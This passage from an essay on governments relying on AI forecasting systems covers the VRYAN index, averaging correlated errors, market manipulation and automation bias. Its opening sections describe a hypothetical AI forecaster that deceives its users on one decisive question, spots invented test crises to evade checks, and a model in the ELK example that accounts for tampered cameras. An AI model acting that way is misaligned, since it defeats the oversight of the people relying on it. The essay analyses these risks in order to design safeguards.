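The hardest case is a system that forecasts accurately for years and then misleads its users on one decisive question. A hostile supplier could build it to do this, or a very capable system might do it to pursue a goal of its own. For example, it might report its best estimate on every ordinary question, but when the cabinet asks whether the neighbouring power's mobilisation will lead to war, report 1% when its best estimate is 40%.

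A scored record can't rule this out. Let d be the probability, in the cabinet's view, that the system is treacherous in this way. An honest system and a treacherous one would give the same answers to all the ordinary questions, so the record has the same likelihood L under both. By Bayes' rule, the cabinet's new estimate is

d × L / (d × L + (1 − d) × L) = d

Even 10,000 good forecasts don't change the estimate. Consistency checks don't solve this, because the system can choose a false set of probabilities and answer every related question from it. The cabinet could ask about invented crises to see whether the answers change when the stakes seem high. But a system with search tools can check whether a crisis is in the news, and a superintelligent forecaster would probably notice much subtler signs that it was invented.

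A system may also mislead people without anyone intending it. The underlying problem is how to make a model report what it has worked out, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, named "eliciting latent knowledge". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look fine whatever is really happening. The model must take the tampering into account to predict the pictures, but the pictures don't show it.

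Developers can't check a forecaster just by asking it questions. They can reward true answers to questions they can answer themselves, but as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, a model that says whatever the questioner believes would earn the same reward, because the questioner is right on those questions. A truthful model would answer differently only when the questioner is mistaken, and nobody can mark those answers. If the developers get some of their own answers wrong, training even favours the model that repeats their mistakes. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

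Forecasting avoids part of this problem, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A system that echoed its users' views about an election would score badly whenever they were wrong. But training on resolved questions teaches a system to predict how people will resolve them, and people usually rely on official figures, news reports or pictures. Suppose the neighbouring navy leaves decoys in harbour when its fleet sails, and analysts resolve questions about the fleet from satellite images. The system would score best by predicting that the fleet will be in harbour, even if its other data make clear that the ships have gone. The cabinet would then be unprepared despite the system's excellent record.

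Since 2021, researchers have tried to read a model's answer from its internal activity instead of its words. A 2022 paper by Collin Burns and others does this with a consistency check. It looks for a signal that behaves like truth, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. However, a signal for what most people believe would also pass that test. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which describes a follow-up project, notes that the most common method is still some form of asking the model for its answer.

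Another possible check is cross-examination. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency tests could expose lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for a human witness with a limited memory, but a system that can calculate the consequences of a false story as easily as those of a true one would have much less trouble keeping its lies consistent.

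### How much deference a record justifies

The cabinet can use arithmetic to weigh the system's record against its own doubts. Suppose it should take a precaution at any risk above 1.5%, and the system forecasts a 1% risk. Before seeing the record, the cabinet thinks there is an 80% chance that the system's 1% forecasts are right and a 20% chance that events it gives a 1% chance actually happen 5% of the time.

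| Record on questions given 1% | Chance that the true rate is 5% | Cabinet's estimate of the risk | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.8% | Yes |
| 10 questions, no events | 14% | 1.6% | Yes |
| 100 questions, one event | 2% | 1.1% | No |

Once the system has answered 100 similar questions, the cabinet should follow its forecast unless it fears deception. If the cabinet sees a 2% chance that the system is hiding a 40% risk, its estimate becomes 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1.1%, or 1.9%, and it should take the precaution after all. Further accurate answers to ordinary questions would not lower that estimate.

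For routine decisions that the cabinet can reverse, such as how much fuel to order next month, a long record on similar questions justifies using the system's numbers instead of the analysts'. When the stakes are high and a precaution has few drawbacks, the cabinet can take it despite a reassuring forecast. But if a forecast seems to justify a pre-emptive strike, acting on a false alarm would start the war. No record that a government could realistically collect would justify a strike based on a forecast alone. The cabinet should treat the forecast as a reason to look for evidence that its own people can check, as the intelligence staff in Kabul did with Raven Sentry's warnings.

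## Relying on a single forecasting system

A cabinet that uses one forecasting system for every question takes on all of that system's mistakes and may have no other estimate that would reveal them. The Soviet leadership came close to this position in the early 1980s. Its security service, the KGB, had built a computer model to warn when an American nuclear attack was becoming likely.

### The VRYAN index

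The model was called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation of "surprise nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in detail in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the US president that a government panel declassified in 2015. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review as saying the model held "over 40,000 weighted elements". These reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy.

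The program reduced all this to Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 but preferred 70 to leave a margin. By 1984 the index had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also repeats a claim, whose source is blacked out, that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks.

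The index measured strength, but the KGB used it to judge the danger of attack. Its analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively superior, so a weak Soviet economy could make an attack look more likely even if nobody in Washington was considering one. The index also had no track record. The United States did not attack, but it might not have attacked at an index of 30 or 90, so the absence of an attack did not show that the index was accurate.

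From 1981 the KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. Their instructions covered the movement of gold on Wall Street, and even of jewellery and rare paintings. In February 1983 it told its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the London officers who worked on this didn't believe an attack was close, but their office sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow. Exaggerated reports could make the danger look greater, and when Moscow saw more danger, it demanded more reports. A Soviet leader who saw alarming reports and a falling index from the computer analysis might have taken them for two independent warnings, although both came from the same programme and reflected the same fear.

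It is unclear how much the index influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any war plans on the index, but suspected that a seemingly scientific model appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

Historians also disagree about the war scare. The board concluded that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an attack, and that their commanders may have suspected that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, was cover for one. The National Security Archive, a group that campaigns for the release of government records, also argues that the scare was real. *A Cold War Conundrum* describes a largely hidden phase that began in 1981 and a more visible one that began in 1983. The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue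 that the intelligence programme was nowhere near operational by the time of Able Archer and that Eastern observers watched the exercise calmly. If he is right, VRYAN brought nobody close to war, but it is still an example of how a single index can shape the evidence people collect to check it.

### What averaging removes

An obvious remedy is to ask several forecasters and average their answers. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Let a forecaster's error be the gap between its forecast and the best probability anyone could have given with the available information. Suppose that n forecasters have errors with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the n separate variances plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

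σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table shows how much of a single forecaster's error variance remains.

| Number of forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% | 90% |

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are about as useful as 1.6 independent ones, and adding 90 more barely helps. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every system puts too much weight on the status quo, their average will too.

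Metaculus's *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots in its tournaments average several forecasts. Averaging repeated runs of one language model reduces the random variation between runs. It does not correct errors that come from something the model has learned wrongly or from a false report that every run retrieves.

### How alike the errors of AI systems are

ρ is hard to measure for forecasts because nobody can observe the best possible probability, so researchers have mostly studied tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes would match a third of the time on a question with three wrong options. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but the larger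 and more accurate models tended to be wrong together even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The trend matters for anyone who plans to check one good system against another, because the best systems may be the ones whose mistakes overlap most. However, the 60% figure is not a value of ρ, and some wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models. Test questions also don't show how models err about wars and elections.

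Averaging forecasts from different models worked well when the models were weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) describes a study by Tetlock and others that took the median forecast of twelve language models. The median had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for a crowd of people, and the difference was not statistically significant. Plain models at the time struggled to beat always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25.

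Today's forecasting systems probably share several sources of error. They run on the same general-purpose language models, as the Hindustan Times points out, so two competing start-ups may rent the same one. They may also miss the same information. *Tetlock Among the Machines* mentions that AI forecasters often can't read web pages that depend on JavaScript, a programming language that many sites use to display their content. If a port authority posts ship movements on such a page, several systems could miss them.

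Market prices are another common influence. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. Any mistake in the price would probably appear in most of those forecasts. However, these correlations don't measure how often the forecasts are wrong together.

Better evidence may come from comparisons such as *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. The group publishes forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch on the same questions, along with the systems' reasons and experts' forecasts. Once enough questions have resolved, researchers can check whether the three systems tend to err in the same direction.

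### How much 7% and 8.8% prove

In 2026 Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's system gave 8.8% and that a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement seems reassuring, especially because nobody can check the answer until 2040.

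However, the gap between two forecasts says nothing about the error they share, because that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If both systems have the same error variance, the average squared gap between them is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

We would therefore expect a gap of 1.8 percentage points between two systems with a typical error of 1.3 points and no correlation between their errors. We would expect the same gap if the typical error were 4 points and the correlation 0.9, or if they were nearly 13 points and 0.99. One question is far too little to estimate the typical error or the correlation, but the calculation shows that a user can't tell from close agreement which of these situations they are in.

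It also matters whether the systems found different evidence. Suppose two systems each began with a forecast of 20% and then found a study that lowered it to 8%. If they found the same study, the combined forecast should still be 8%. If they found separate studies of equal strength, a forecaster who knew of both should lower the odds twice, which gives a forecast of about 3%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 8% in either case, so a user can learn more by comparing the systems' sources than by comparing their forecasts.

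Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with checks on data centres to enforce it. The answers were 1% and 2.2%. That gap is smaller in percentage points, but a government that takes precautions at any risk above 1.5% would act on the second forecast and not the first.

He rejected both answers because he thought such systems are probably not good at forecasting unprecedented events over long periods. If he is right, the two systems share an error, and their agreement makes it harder to notice. But his own movement has put its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

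### When the best system beats a committee

As in the venture study, averaging can also make a forecast worse if some of the forecasters are much less accurate than the best one. Suppose a second system's typical error is k times the best system's. The simple average of the two is more accurate than the best system alone only if

k² + 2ρk < 3

The more correlated two systems' errors are, the closer in accuracy the systems must be for the second to help. If the errors are uncorrelated, the second system's typical error can be up to 1.73 times as large as the first's. The limit falls to 1.23 times at a correlation of 0.6 and 1.05 times at 0.9.

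FutureEval's results in summer 2026 show how much the choice of members can matter. A team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, with a score of −0.26, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The larger team gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did, for example 62% where they said 70%. Every team of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. A large crowd can't make up for weak members if they err in the same direction, for instance by hedging towards 50%. Metaculus could choose the best ten only because it had scored the bots on other questions, so a government without such a record would have to guess which systems to leave out.

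Research on other tasks also suggests that one AI agent is often enough. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests in which a single agent nearly always did at least as well as a team using the same amount of computation, although teams did better when the researchers corrupted the text the agents had to use. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* covers 180 experiments in which teams ranged from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams did well when they could split the work into separate parts, as in financial analysis, and badly when each step depended on the last.

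Neither study tested forecasting. Research for a forecast is usually easy to divide among agents, with each looking into a different part of the question. A cabinet with one clearly superior system should probably give that system most or all of the weight in the final probability. It may still want a weaker system that uses different sources, because a disagreement between the two can be a sign that something has gone wrong.

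### When everyone uses the same system

Suppose ten allied countries each have a system that misses 5% of blockades, and a hostile navy blockades all ten. If the systems are independent, the chance that no country gets a warning is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same system and it makes the same mistake for each of them, the chance is 5%. The average number of unprepared countries is 0.5 in both cases, but sharing a system is riskier because allies can lend fuel to one unprepared country but not to all ten.

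A shared system can also lower the average quality of decisions, even without such a dramatic failure. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this for hypothetical employers ranking the same applicants in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same variety.

An invented example shows the effect. Exactly one of three start-ups will succeed. Companies A and B each buy one, in random order, and the second buyer chooses from the remaining two. Each company's own analysts rank the start-up that will succeed first 50% of the time, and the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. An AI forecasting system ranks it first 60% of the time. When any of these rankings puts the wrong start-up first, the one that will succeed is equally likely to be second or third.

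| Who uses the AI system | A's chance of buying the success | B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Only A | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Both companies end up slightly worse off when both use the more accurate system. If the system's first choice is wrong, the company that buys second takes the next option from the same faulty ranking, whereas a separate team of analysts would have assessed the options independently. Yet each company gains by using the system whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop. If the system were 70% accurate instead of 60%, the added accuracy would outweigh the loss, and both companies would be better off sharing it.

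In financial markets, similar strategies can make investors sell at the same time. In August 2007, many hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that one or more large funds had sold quickly, which moved prices against other funds with similar holdings and led them to sell too. If many funds used the same AI forecasting system, a lower forecast could lead them all to sell. Their sales would push the price down, and if the system treated the price as evidence, it might lower its forecast again.

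The price also becomes less useful as a check on the system's forecasts. A market price is valuable partly because it combines the opinions of people who know different things. If most of the money follows one system, the price mostly reflects that system's forecast, so a user learns little by comparing the two.

### Planting false evidence

An opponent who knows what a system retrieves can try to mislead it. Suppose the neighbouring power is preparing its blockade, and a prediction market gives it a 12% chance. The neighbour's agents sell 100,000 contracts at an average of 8 cents and push the price down to 5 cents. If the cabinet's system averages its own estimate of 12% with the price, it now reports 8.5%. That is below the 10% at which the cabinet would stockpile, so the port has no reserves when the blockade begins. The agents lose about $92,000 on their contracts, which is trivial for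 a state.

When an attacker sells contracts to lower a price, other traders can profit by buying them. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that this chance of profit may attract better-informed traders and make the price more accurate. This defence depends on traders having their own estimates, so it weakens if most of them use systems that interpret a lower price as evidence of a lower risk. It also takes time, and an attacker may need the false price for only a day.

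Misleading a forecasting system with false news may cost even less. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Those chatbots are now old, and a forecasting system that filters its sources should do better. But a network that publishes one story on many sites can fool filters that look for agreement between sources.

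Attackers can also try to remove true information. Astral Codex Ten mentions rare cases in which prediction market bettors threatened journalists to make them cover up facts that would have lost the bettors money. A forecasting system would not find a report that a journalist was too frightened to publish.

### Dependence on the supplier

A firm that runs the only forecasting system a government trusts has considerable power over that government. The firm can raise its price or stop the service, perhaps during the crisis the government wanted it for. The firm also learns what the government is worried about. Someone who sees 40 questions in a week about one strait can guess where the next naval deployment will be. And if the firm replaces the underlying model, the old system's record is no longer good evidence of how accurate the new one is.

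Switching to another forecasting firm may not reduce a government's dependence on a single system if both firms use the same language model. Harford finds it "not wholly reassuring" that the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind these forecasts. Even if the firm is honest, an ordinary outage would leave the cabinet without forecasts. The harm would be greater if the government had dismissed its own analysts.

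### People who stop checking

Governments usually promise that a person will review what a machine recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it, weakens that protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

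The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of those scans.

The radiologists could see the scan, but a minister who reads "12%" has nothing comparable to look at. The bias may therefore be stronger in forecasting, though this experiment can't show that. Alexander expects people to accept a precise probability more readily from an AI than from a person, because science fiction has led them to imagine machines talking that way. He also doubts that better forecasts will change many minds, since people already ignore the AI advice they have. He could be right on both points if officials accept forecasts that suit them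 and find reasons to dismiss the rest.

Deferring less to a forecasting system can reduce accuracy, because people often make good forecasts worse. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could change a computer's figures. In three companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes helped most, probably because staff made them when they knew something specific, such as a planned promotion. Small changes often reduced accuracy. Increases were much less likely to help than reductions, which suggests that the staff were too optimistic.

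A sensible rule would let analysts change a forecast only if they can name a fact the system did not have. It would stop most adjustments that look harmless, and the analysts' record would soon show whether the rest helped.

### What people learn by forecasting

Harford argues that forecasts are often valuable because of the work that goes into them, and accuracy scores don't measure what is lost when an AI system does that work. He compares this to asking a language model for an essay. The text may be excellent, but the person misses the thinking that drafting and redrafting require. A scenario exercise similarly makes experts and decision-makers work through together, in an orderly way, what might happen and how they would respond.

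Harford cites research by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He presumes this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. Reading a forecast would probably not have the same effect, since the reader doesn't have to look for reasons why they might be wrong.

Working through how a blockade might begin could help the cabinet most when the forecasting system fails. Ministers who have done this will recognise the early signs without being told, and will already have argued about who gets fuel first. Seeing only a 12% probability of a blockade would not prepare them to do either.

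The argument is weaker where people were not already making careful forecasts. Alexander estimates that human superforecasters may take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars for one question, so few institutions use them. Most decisions would otherwise be based on an unexamined hunch, and an AI forecast that takes five minutes and includes reasons and sources could start a discussion that would not have happened without it. That will depend on whether officials read the forecast before or after they have thought about the question.

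### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest way to protect against automation bias is to have analysts write down their own probability before they see the system's. This also keeps them in practice and produces a record of how often they and the system are wrong on the same questions. It takes too much of analysts' time for a large ministry to do it for every question, but the ministry could do it for all decisions that are hard to reverse and a random tenth of the others.

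A second AI system should use a different language model from the first and, if possible, different data. Mantic, for instance, gives its system specialised, paywalled data. Bots that use more sources also seem to be more accurate. The winning bots described in Metaculus' *FutureEval* used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, although their developers may simply have been more diligent in general. A second forecast costs only a few dollars, but averaging it with the first will reduce accuracy if the second system is much weaker. The cabinet can avoid this by using the second forecast only as a check, with analysts investigating whenever the two forecasts differ by more than a set amount. The analysts will spend some of their time on false alarms, and the check will miss cases where both systems make the same mistake.

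Analysts can test whether a forecast depends on planted evidence by running the system again with some of the evidence removed. If removing one news site lowers the forecast chance of a blockade from 12% to 4%, they should check that site. At FutureSearch's price of $8 a forecast, leaving out 212 sources one at a time would cost about $1,700, while leaving them out in ten groups would cost $80. Removing one group at a time would still miss a false story that appears in every group. Analysts should also ask for a forecast without market prices, which will often be less accurate but shows how much the system depends on them.

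A contract can reduce the government's dependence on the supplier. The government could insist on running the system on its own computers, where the firm can't see the questions, and on keeping the same version until it has tested the next one. Running the system itself requires expensive hardware and skilled staff, and some firms will refuse to hand over their models. Keeping an old version can also make forecasts much less accurate than they could be when the technology is improving quickly. A government that had stopped updating its system in mid-2025 would have missed nearly all of the improvement that Metaculus recorded by the following spring.

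The last safeguard is to give each serious explanation two weights, one for how likely it is and one for how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended this in its criticism of US intelligence on the war scare. Estimates in 1984 had stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of war. The Board objected less to that conclusion than to the way analysts had settled on a single answer.

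As an invented example, suppose analysts had thought the Soviet warnings 60% likely to be propaganda, 25% likely to reflect a power struggle in Moscow and 15% likely to be sincere. Suppose also that the harm from wrongly rejecting each explanation was 1, 2 and 100, respectively. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding harm gives 0.6, 0.5 and 15, so the least likely explanation deserved the most attention. An AI forecasting system can supply the probabilities, but the cabinet has to decide how bad each mistake would be.

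This method leads to more precautions, most of which will turn out to be unnecessary. Some can also be dangerous, because the other side is watching. During Able Archer, American officers saw signs that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert, but did not respond. The board thought they were right, although they had acted on instinct and without guidance. A cabinet that fears a blockade can fill its fuel tanks without causing much alarm, but if it puts its navy on alert, the neighbouring power's own forecasting system may treat that as a sign of attack.
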